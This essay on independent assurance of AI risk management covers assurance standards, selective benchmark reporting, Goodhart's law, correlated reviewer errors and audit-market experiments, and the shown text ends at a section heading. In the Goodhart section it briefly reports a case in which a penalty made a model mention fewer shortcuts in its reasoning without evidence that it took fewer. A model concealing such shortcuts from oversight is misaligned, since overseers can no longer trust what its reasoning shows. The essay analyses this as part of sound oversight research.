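# Independent assurance of AI risk management and its separation from internal measurement

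## Measuring risk, validating the measurement and assuring the whole: terms and parties

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) track its risks with numbers called risk metrics, such as scores on safety tests, counts of incidents, staff survey results and the share of harmful requests that a safeguard stops. The organisation that owns the risk usually both produces and reports these metrics. Independent assurance is a different activity, in which someone with no interests that would bias their judgement examines the evidence and gives a reasoned opinion on whether a claim, or a whole system of risk management, meets stated criteria. Other people then rely on that opinion. In financial auditing, for example, a company draws up its own accounts, and an auditor who had no hand in them tells shareholders whether they are fair.

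AI developers face the question now because their systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts, while more people depend on them and many safety details stay confidential (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). Legislators have started asking it too. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, the AI auditor Shea Brown (2026) describes a Virginia law of April 2026 that orders a study of whether independent organisations could verify AI models.

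### One figure, three questions

Suppose a developer reports that a filter on its AI model blocks 99% of requests for help that could lead to a biological weapon.

Measuring a risk means establishing a figure for it. Suppose the developer's staff wrote 1,000 requests that company policy prohibits, sent them to the model and counted 990 blocks. The measured block rate is 99%, but chance alone leaves some doubt about the true rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 98.2% to 99.5%. If the staff had sent only 100 requests and counted 99 blocks, the measured rate would be the same, but the interval would run from about 94.6% to 99.8%. In internal measurement, the organisation that owns the risk produces and reports such figures itself.

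Validating the figure means checking whether it is sound for its purpose. If the developer cites the 99% to show that the filter keeps a would-be weapon maker from getting help, counting single requests may be the wrong measure, because someone whose request fails can reword it. If every rewording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a person who tried 100 of them would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so the 63% only illustrates how a determined attacker's chance of success can differ from the chance that a single request gets through.

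The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls one form of this work methodology review. The reviewer examines construct validity (whether the test captures the ability that leads to harm), coverage, and technical choices such as scoring. In the Forum's example, a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure the ability to make a weapon, or it may measure ordinary microbiology. A reviewer of the 99% figure would ask whether the 1,000 requests included multi-step plans and came from users of varying skill. A review on paper cannot catch mistakes that arise when the test runs, so the Forum also describes replication, in which an outsider reruns the test. Replication can expose a biased scoring method or a result that shifts with small changes in the wording of the prompts.

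Even if the 99% figure holds up to all of this, it doesn't show who decided to measure this filter, whether 99% is good enough, whether the filter runs on every product, or what anyone does about the other 1%. Assuring the whole means giving an independent opinion on whether the system that chooses, produces and acts on such figures is adequate, and whether people follow it. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging an organisation's risk from one component in isolation. In their account, risk comes from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices together, and a model can do harm without ever leaving the company. A filter on the public product, for example, does nothing about staff who use an unfiltered version internally.

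The Forum's closest equivalent is what it calls holistic review, in which an outsider traces the developer's reasoning from test results to a decision and looks for flaws such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. This serves much of the same purpose, but the Forum concedes that documents show how the system is meant to work rather than how it works day to day. A reviewer who only reads them can therefore judge whether the system is adequate, but has much less evidence of whether anyone follows it.

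### What a risk approach consists of

A developer starts managing risk by listing the harms it has identified, such as biological misuse. For each harm, it needs metrics and thresholds at which it must act. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process at the leading developers. Staff first test whether a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. If it does, they apply mitigations and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The mitigations are controls, such as the biology filter, a limit on who may use the model, or a rule that a senior person must approve its release.

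The remaining parts concern people more than technology. Decision rights determine who may release the model and who may stop a release when the filter scores 96% instead of 99%. Incident handling covers who is told when a prohibited request gets through, how quickly they are told, and whether the test set changes afterwards. Board oversight means directors receive the figures, understand their limits and can overrule the managers who produced them.

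The metric is one item on this list, and a developer could report an accurate score of 99% while failing on all the others. For example, it might have no threshold, so that no score could delay a release, or it might have a threshold that the head of product can waive.

*Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of the AI accountability report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, lists what an audit should examine, most of which a test score does not cover. NTIA wants auditors to ask whether the system is fit for its actual use, whether the organisation monitors it periodically and remedies new risks, whether documentation is sufficient, and whether someone inside the organisation with enough power, and no direct part in developing or operating the system, reviews it. NTIA acknowledges that insiders have better access to the relevant material and that their methods were more mature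 in 2024 than those of outsiders. It still judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, since organisations may go easier on themselves than an outsider would.

The same parts exist, on a smaller scale, in organisations that only deploy AI. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a prototype assurance process and tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interview everyone from leaders to end users about how the system came about and inspect data, models and test results, because they consider process and outcome each an incomplete signal. They acknowledge that two applications and six expert interviews are early evidence, and they do not claim to show that a better process causes better outcomes.

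### The parties to an assurance engagement

Accountants settled the vocabulary of assurance long before AI developers needed it. The main text is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for assurance on matters other than historical financial information.

The standard separates the thing examined from the information about it. In the example, the filter's behaviour is the "underlying subject matter". The criteria are the benchmarks, here a definition of a prohibited request, a test procedure and a scoring rule. Applying the criteria to the filter produces the "subject matter information", which is the 99% figure. A misstatement is any difference, including an omission, between the reported information and what proper application of the criteria would have produced. The standard also describes five roles.

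| Role | Task | In the filter example | Which roles may combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing examined | The developer | May also measure (unless the practitioner does) and may hire the practitioner; may be one of the intended users, never the only one |
| Measurer or evaluator | Applies the criteria and produces the figure | The developer's test team, or a laboratory it hires | May be the responsible party; is the practitioner only in a direct engagement |
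| Engaging party | Agrees the terms with the practitioner | The developer, a regulator or a large customer | May be the responsible party or an intended user |
| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and gives the conclusion | The assurer | Never the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user |
| Intended users | Make decisions on the strength of the information | Directors, customers, insurers, regulators | Must include somebody besides the responsible party |

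The strictest rules apply to the practitioner, and they are narrow. The standard allows a developer to choose the assurer, agree the terms and write the report under examination. A separate independence requirement keeps the practitioner honest in that arrangement, under an ethics code that names five threats to judgement: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation.

The intended users can be inside the company. For example, a supervisory board may seek assurance about information from the executive board. The three lines model, a common division of risk roles within organisations, gives internal audit a comparable task. Assurance does not relieve the developer of its own work, because the IAASB makes the measurer responsible for having a reasonable basis for the figure, whether or not a practitioner will report on it.

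### Who does the measuring

In an attestation engagement, someone other than the assurer does the measuring. For example, the developer tests its filter and states that it blocks 99% of prohibited requests under a described procedure, and the assurer concludes whether that statement is free from material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the assurer itself applies the criteria to the filter and presents its own figure along with its conclusion. The IAASB expressly rules out turning a direct engagement into an attestation engagement by having the developer sign a statement that accepts responsibility for the assurer's figure.

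Attestation is the more common form. According to ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, this is because managers run the business and should be able to make claims about it. Their written description also identifies the controls that the opinion covers. Without it, readers of an opinion on a developer's "biology safeguards" would not know which safeguards the assurer meant.

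ICAEW questions the independence of direct engagements, even though the developer does not produce the figure, because an assurer who produces a number and then gives an opinion on it is reviewing its own work. ICAEW finds it hard to reconcile some such engagements with the independence rules, and says many practitioners are wary of them unless law or regulation requires a direct report. The concern is a strong one for AI, where building a test of biological misuse involves many contestable choices. One way to address it is for a specialist laboratory to measure the filter and a different firm to give assurance on the laboratory's result. The standard permits this, because the measurer in an attestation engagement can be a third party.

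### How sure the assurer has to be

Every engagement is also either a reasonable or a limited assurance engagement. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion, for instance that the developer's claim about its filter is fairly stated. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk and states the conclusion in a negative form, saying that, based on the procedures performed, nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

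Reasonable assurance takes considerably more work than limited assurance. For limited assurance on the 99% figure, the practitioner must consider the process that produced it, and might ask staff how they ran the test, recompute the percentage and follow up anything odd. For reasonable assurance, the IAASB also requires the practitioner to understand the internal controls over the figure and to obtain evidence, beyond what staff say, that those controls exist. For example, the practitioner would want to see that nobody can delete a failed run unnoticed. If the opinion relies on such a control, the practitioner must also test whether it operated effectively.

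According to the IAASB, practitioners cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance. Limited assurance can fall anywhere from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable, so the assurance report has to summarise the procedures. Reasonable assurance is still less than certainty, because practitioners test selectively and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. A practitioner who cannot find enough evidence for a reasonable assurance opinion may not switch to a limited assurance one for that reason.

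### What does not count as assurance

A laboratory that runs 1,000 prompts through one model and reports the score has performed a test. The test may be excellent, and an assurer may use it as evidence, but the laboratory has not given an opinion against criteria for others to rely on. Two related services also fall outside the standard. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the parties agree on the steps beforehand and the practitioner reports factual findings without a conclusion. In a consulting engagement, the practitioner gives advice, generally for the client's benefit alone.

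An accurate assurance report can still mislead if its subject is too narrow. The IAASB gives the example of a company that commissions assurance on its environmentally beneficial programmes while larger ones with worse results go unreported, and it suggests that practitioners consider this before accepting the work. Similarly, an AI developer with a strong biology filter and a weak cyberattack filter could commission assurance on the biology filter alone.

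People disagree about which subject of assurance matters most. Brown, whose firm BABL AI audits AI systems, thinks the most important questions are about how particular systems behave. He argues that certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, shows that an organisation has a conforming governance process, but that a company with excellent paperwork can still deploy a biased hiring model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) draws the same distinction between certifying the process and examining one system's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that sound tests of single systems will be mistaken for assurance about the company, and they propose a scale, AI Assurance Levels, for how much an audit establishes. These positions are compatible, because an opinion on a developer's whole approach to risk would be poorly supported if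 the assurer never traced a figure like the 99% back to the raw test results.

Accountants class an audit as one kind of assurance engagement, whereas Kim and colleagues treat it as one major element of assurance, a broader activity. In their usage, an audit looks at outcomes, mostly after deployment, and tends to be punitive, while assurance also covers processes, runs throughout a system's life and helps to improve it. An assessor who recommends improvements and later returns to judge them faces the self-review threat. Kim and colleagues also define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition includes a colleague from another department.

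A harder problem is the shortage of criteria. The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and "prohibited biology requests" does not meet that standard until somebody writes down what is prohibited. Brown reports that audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, for which the European Commission took ISAE 3000 as its benchmark, went fairly well on procedures. He says auditors struggled to assess the behaviour of algorithms, for which each firm had to devise its own criteria. Brown has a commercial interest in the accountants' model, but this part of his account suggests that the model is not ready.

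Lack of expertise is another constraint, since few accountants can judge a biology test. The standard lets them use outside experts if they check each expert's competence and any interests that threaten the expert's objectivity. The practitioner alone remains responsible for the conclusion. Amendments on using such experts apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to RSM's *IAASB issues new amendments on using the work of external experts*.

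Sustainability reporting has been through a similar stage. Practitioners have worked under ISAE 3000, but the IAASB has written a dedicated standard that takes over in December 2026 in jurisdictions that adopt the board's standards, as Accounting Today's *IAASB adds guidance on sustainability assurance* reports. The board is at an earlier stage with AI. Its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) mentions "AI and cybersecurity assurance" as a proposed new entry in its catalogue of technology matters, and board staff are due to report in December on the other kinds of assurance work done under ISAE 3000.

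## Theory: why a risk figure cannot vouch for itself

A developer can report a 99% block rate in good faith and still mislead readers about the risk. The figure may omit some of the traffic or be the best of several results, or staff may have worked on improving the figure instead of reducing the risk. Readers also have reason to discount a number from a party that benefits when the risk looks low. A reviewer who shares the developer's assumptions may repeat its mistakes.

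### What the figure leaves out

A filter's block rate covers only the requests that reach the filter. Suppose 90% of prohibited requests reach it and the other 10% go to an older product that has no filter. If the filter misses 1% of the prohibited requests it receives, it lets through 0.9% of the total, and the older product lets through another 10%. In total, 10.9% of prohibited requests get through, rather than the 1% a reader might infer from the block rate.

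Improving the filter would barely help. With a block rate of 99.9%, about 10.1% of prohibited requests would still get through, whereas extending the existing filter to half of the unfiltered traffic would cut the total to about 6%. The total could also be much higher, because people who want prohibited help have a reason to look for the unfiltered product. If half of all prohibited requests went there, 50.5% would get through.

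Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives the example of a toxicity test that omits coded hate speech, so its estimates are precise but incomplete. Tamper-proof records don't solve it either, because a record can be authentic and still incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a verification service that stored digital fingerprints of web pages and had to exclude 82 addresses because its tool might have read only part of the page.

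Ghanem and Al-Bander propose noting in every important record whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it excludes. A developer can partly fix coverage gaps this way without outside help. But it can declare only the gaps it knows about, and readers can't tell whether its list is complete.

One thing no risk estimate can fully cover is the chance that its own reasoning is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the probability a reader needs is

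P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The second term is then one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's estimate. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

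Correcting for extra uncertainty matters most when a developer argues that a catastrophe is very unlikely. An estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so the correction can only meaningfully raise it. For most risks, extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate, and for an everyday risk of 10%, the correction may change almost nothing.

### Choosing which result to report

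Suppose a developer runs five equally noisy tests of one filter and reports only the lowest leak rate, meaning the share of prohibited requests that get through. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the reported figure will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations below the true rate. When the true rate is 1%, a test of 1,000 requests has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so the developer would report about 0.65% on average. The developer would have made no false statement, because one of its tests did produce the reported figure.

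*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between two AI models' answers. The organisers let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. The best score from 27 independent tries is on average about two standard deviations too high.

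This matters more when the noise is larger. Messing estimates that picking the best of 27 would add about 45 points to a model's rating in a sample of 4,676 votes, but only about 10 points with the number of votes a typical model has at launch. If a single AI judge with a single prompt replaced the human voters, the gain at launch would be about 41 points, because more votes don't average out the errors particular to one judge.

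The effect also shrinks when the tries resemble each other. If the errors of the five tests correlate at 0.5, the average understatement falls from 1.16 to 0.82 standard deviations, and at 0.9 it falls to 0.37. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions of a model distort a comparison about as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would. On another leaderboard, they examined 394 claims that one model outranks the next and found that ordinary noise was a larger problem than selection, since 391 of the claims lacked statistical support even before any allowance for selection.

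Selection is also not always visible in the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading developers report with those on other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant sign of gaming or strategic reporting. This is somewhat reassuring, but the benchmarks tested ability, where developers want high scores, rather than danger.

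The remedy for selection is to disclose every run. A reader who sees one published score can't correct for the unpublished runs without knowing how many there were and how closely they were related. Yang and Chen instead calculate how many undisclosed runs there could have been with the claim still holding. An assurer with access to the test logs could count them.

### Figures that become targets

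In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in a later form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

The regressional variant can arise from measurement error alone. Suppose a developer picks the best-scoring of many candidate filters, and the filters' true quality varies as much as the test's errors do. If the chosen filter scores 0.6 percentage points better than average, it will really be only about 0.3 points better, because the developer has selected for lucky errors as well as for quality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact metric.

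In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, optimizing a metric leads to conditions where it no longer tracks the intended goal as it did before. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits, so its readings no longer predict damage as they did in weaker winds. Similarly, a rise in a filter's score from 80% to 95% may reflect better recognition of dangerous biology, while a rise from 99% to 99.99% may come from blocking every question that mentions a microbe.

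The causal variant occurs when someone changes the metric without changing what it was meant to measure. Suppose a filter fails to block 10 of 1,000 test requests, and staff add those 10 to a list of blocked phrases. The measured block rate rises from 99% to 100%, but the rate on fresh requests is still about 99%. Google described a related accident in 2026, in which a penalty reduced the shortcuts a model mentioned in its reasoning, but this was not evidence that the model took fewer shortcuts.

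The adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals. According to a doubtful story, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A developer that ties bonuses to the block rate gives its staff a similar reason to fill the test with easily blocked requests.

Making a metric a target does not always ruin it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the metric and the goal diverge by an extreme amount. If extreme divergences are common enough, optimizing the metric further can damage the goal, which they call the strong form of the law. In the weak form, further optimization is useless but not harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also describes cases in which the law holds and cases in which it doesn't.

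A developer rarely knows which case it is in, but an assurer can get some evidence by testing the filter on requests the developer has never seen. In the example of the blocked phrases, a fresh set of 1,000 requests would produce about 10 failures and show that the 100% figure was false. But if the assurer used the same set every year, that set would become a target too, so Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria to be protected against gaming.

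### Why readers discount a figure from an interested party

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and wants something different. Here the principal might be a regulator, a customer or the developer's own board, and the agent is whoever produces the risk figure. The developer knows how it chose its tests and what it left out. It also gains from a low figure, which can bring an earlier release or an easier sale.

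Suppose half of all developers have strong filters and half have weak ones. All those with strong filters report 99%, and so do 40% of those with weak ones, while the rest admit the weakness. For a reader who sees a report of 99%, the chance that the filter is strong is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. If a check exposes 70% of the misleading reports before publication, the chance rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.06), or about 89%.

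Honest developers have something to gain from verification, because without it readers discount their figures along with everyone else's. The argument holds even if most developers are honest, as long as readers can't tell which ones aren't.

Reports can also become more believable without verification. If the threat of lawsuits led 90% of developers with weak filters to admit it, readers could be about 91% confident in a report of 99% without any check. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also proposes requiring a model's documentation, usage policy and licence to agree with one another, which makes selective disclosure harder to keep up. It still recommends third-party audits as a supplement. Legal penalties depend on somebody discovering the truth, which may not happen until it is too late if harm is rare or hard to trace.

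The discount should also apply to an assurer whom the developer chooses and pays. Researchers tested this kind of arrangement in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Even a reviewer with no financial interest in the result may add little. Suppose the developer's own tests miss a hazard 20% of the time and an outside reviewer misses it 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss is

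0.2 × 0.3 + ρ × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7).

| Correlation of errors | Both miss the hazard | Share of the developer's misses that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 24% |
| 0.76 (about the highest possible here) | 20% | None |

A reviewer who reuses the developer's test requests, scoring rules and list of hazards will be near the bottom of the table. They can still catch arithmetic mistakes, but are likely to miss a hazard that isn't on the list.

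Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help much. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics in which n reviewers whose errors correlate at ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five reviewers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes.

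Teams that work separately do not necessarily make independent errors. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander recount, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes the same pattern in breast cancer screening, where lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

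Assurers who use AI to review AI also face the risk that both models make the same errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. Choosing a reviewing model from a different company reduces the overlap. But *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues, about software review, that reviewers also need something external to check against, such as a written specification of what the software should do, because without one they can't notice a requirement that nobody wrote down.

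This argument's main weakness is that people rarely know the correlation. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes measuring it by comparing two reviewers' errors on the same cases, but this is possible only where somebody can establish the right answer, and for rare catastrophes there may be few such cases or none. The figure of 0.5 is therefore an illustration, but the direction of the effect isn't in doubt. An assurer who uses different tests and a different list of hazards is worth more than one who repeats the developer's work.

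### Insiders know more, and outsiders cost more

A developer's staff understand its systems better than an outsider does, but an outsider whose errors are independent of theirs can still reduce missed hazards more than a second internal team can. Suppose a developer's team misses 20% of hazards. If a second internal team also misses 20%, and its errors correlate with the first team's at 0.8, the two teams will both miss the same 16.8% of hazards. An outsider who misses 60% of hazards, but independently of the first team, would reduce that overlap to 12%.

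However, an outsider who missed more than 84% would do worse than the second team. The objection is therefore a good reason to give assurers access and require expertise, but weak grounds for doing without them. It also leaves room for assurers inside the organisation, and US banking regulators hold that the rigour of a review matters more than the reviewer's organisational position.

NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) recommends a mix of internal and independent evaluation, in which internal assessments help an organisation find its own risks and then give independent evaluators much of the material they verify.

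Cost is a more serious objection. Suppose a hazard is present, missing it would cost a small firm $100,000, and finding it would prevent the loss. If a reviewer's errors are independent of the firm's and the review cuts the chance of missing the hazard from 20% to 6%, it is worth $14,000 to the firm. If the reviewer's errors correlate with the firm's at 0.5, the review is worth only about $4,800. In either case, a $50,000 review would cost more than it is worth. If the possible loss were $1 billion, even the review with correlated errors would be worth about $48 million.

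For low-stakes uses of AI, outside assurance can cost more than it is worth, and a check by a colleague from another team may be enough. Ord and colleagues similarly say that an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves more analysis, while the same added chance of a house fire doesn't. NTIA suggests independent evaluation for the riskiest systems.

Delay and secrecy make assurance more expensive, even when the stakes are high. According to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, so they want conclusions to lapse when their key assumptions no longer hold. To protect secrets, they suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. These measures take time and money, and each additional person with access could leak the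 secrets. That limits how often and how deeply assurers can examine the most sensitive systems, but other industries already share secrets with auditors on similar terms.

### Assurance as ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits joined the financial kind. Auditors often can't examine the activity itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. Organisations respond by producing records that are easy to audit. Power worried that the audit can then reassure everyone involved while revealing little about how well a hospital treats its patients or a school teaches its pupils.

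Such a ritual can be worse than no check. In the earlier example, readers had 71% confidence in an unchecked report and 89% in one that had passed a check that exposes 70% of misleading reports. If the check actually exposes none, confidence should stay at 71%, but readers who trust the assurer will raise theirs to 89%.

It is unclear how often auditing turns into ritual. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three criticisms of the original book: it concentrated on Britain, lacked a theory of how the effects persist and change, and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they showed the effect. Such cases can show that auditing sometimes becomes ritual, but not how often. Power has since offered a model of how audit trails shape organisations in response to the critics.

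The critique is strong against assurance that consists of reading policies and confirming that they exist, but much weaker against an assurer who runs new tests, traces figures back to raw results and can publish an unfavourable opinion. Even then, a favourable opinion can become a target in Goodhart's sense, and Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that AI auditing could become a checkbox exercise.

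### Who checks the assurer

If a developer's figures need checking because the developer has its own interests, the same reasoning applies to the assurer and to whoever checks the assurer. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. If Ann pays Bob a flat wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for every mismatch, he can invent mismatches, and if she pays for clean reports, he can file them without counting.

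Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob only for correct reports, which means a mismatch on those nights and no mismatch on the others. Suppose Ann takes money one night in ten, and pays 10 units for a correct report of a mismatch and 1.11 for a correct report that all is well. If Bob never counts, he earns an average of 1 unit a night whichever answer he gives. If he counts and reports honestly, he earns an average of 2, so he does better by counting as long as he values the effort at less than 1 unit. Airport security officials do something similar when they superimpose images of bombs on baggage inspectors' X-ray screens. A regulator could likewise plant known faults in a developer's test records and see whether the assurer finds them.

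The scheme fails if somebody tells Bob which nights Ann took the money, and the most pessimistic result is also about collusion. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models an endless chain in which each monitor checks the one before. The monitors care only about money, their investigations sometimes fail, and any two neighbours can make a corrupt bargain. To prevent a bargain, the reward for exposing a neighbour must be at least as large as the neighbour's fine, or the two would do better to hide the offence and share the gain. But a large reward tempts a monitor to make accusations without investigating, and only a larger fine, backed by another monitor, can deter that. The rewards therefore have to grow without limit along the chain. A limited budget makes this impossible, and monitors who foresee that have no reason to investigate honestly, even at the start.

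The proof is sound, but it assumes worse conditions than assurers usually face. Some monitors do have ethical motives, and Strulovici takes the result to show how much institutions depend on them. In the model, only the next monitor can expose a false claim, but incidents, whistleblowers and outsiders who rerun a test can also expose false claims about AI systems. Where assurers and developers can collude freely and no such evidence ever surfaces, the regress does defeat the case for assurance.

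A chain of reviewers can be useful without being endless. If each new reviewer independently misses 30% of the hazards that remain, the first cuts the chance of a miss from 20% to 6%, the second to 1.8% and the third to about 0.5%. Ord and colleagues answer a similar charge of hopelessness by pointing out that a second independent argument reduces doubt, though it can't remove it all. Eventually, another layer costs more than the reduction in risk is worth. In US financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms and can punish them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. Brundage and colleagues propose a comparable "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

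## Experiments: who chooses and pays the checker

In most audit markets, the organisation under examination chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The effect of this on the results is hard to measure from ordinary records, because a favourable report may come from a lenient auditor or from a client with no problems to report. Experiments can separate these two explanations by changing the arrangement for some clients and not others. Most of the good experiments come from fields other than AI.

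### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly audits. For the plants in this experiment, a private firm visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney smoke. The plant's owner chooses and pays the firm. The formal safeguards are strict: audit teams must requalify every two years, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors can lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet owners reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and inventing readings.

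Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, as reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In 2009 and 2010, 233 randomly chosen plants out of 473 around Ahmedabad and Surat came under the new system, and the other 240 kept the old one.

| Component | Old system | New system | Reason for the change |
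|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The owner chooses | The researchers assign one at random | Owners can't shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one |
| Payment | The owner pays a negotiated price | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year | The fee covers the cost of measuring and doesn't depend on the result |
| Re-checks | None | Engineering colleges re-measure a random 20% of readings without warning, typically within two weeks | Auditors who invent readings risk exposure |
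| Accuracy bonus (second year only) | None | The most accurate half earn 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Honest measurement pays better |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants that were still under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

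Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution as lower than it was. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

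Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the drop. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

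Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, the average reading at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Capping a few extreme readings from very dirty plants in the comparison group reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. Closure notices and orders to cut off a plant's utilities made up more than 70% of the regulator's responses to readings above ten times the limit, but under 10% of its responses to readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

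### Which component did the work

The experiment can't show the effect of each component separately, because every plant under the new system got the whole package. Testing them separately would have required many more plants, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some components would work alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no re-checks could keep the extra money without doing better audits. If there were re-checks but owners still chose their auditors, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

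When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This hints that the bonus had an effect, but it started everywhere at once, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump. Audit firms that had recently faced a re-check also became more accurate at plants under the old system, which suggests that the re-checks had an effect of their own.

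Italy provides better evidence on the effect of who appoints the auditor. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied a 2011 reform that replaced auditors appointed by mayors with auditors assigned to municipalities at random. The reform reached municipalities at different times, so she could compare those already under it with those still waiting. Municipalities with randomly assigned auditors improved their budget balances and repaid more debt, mostly by collecting more tax. The effect was larger where mayors had previously had the most scope to capture their auditors, and where the auditors had more expertise. She measured the health of municipal finances rather than the accuracy of audit reports, so her results support random appointment less directly than re-checking the reports would.

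India has since adopted part of the Gujarat package nationally. The Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment of auditors and bar them from checking their own earlier work. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and still include audits assigned by a project's owner in the list of an auditor's tasks, so it isn't clear how much choice owners will lose.

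### Bias in good faith

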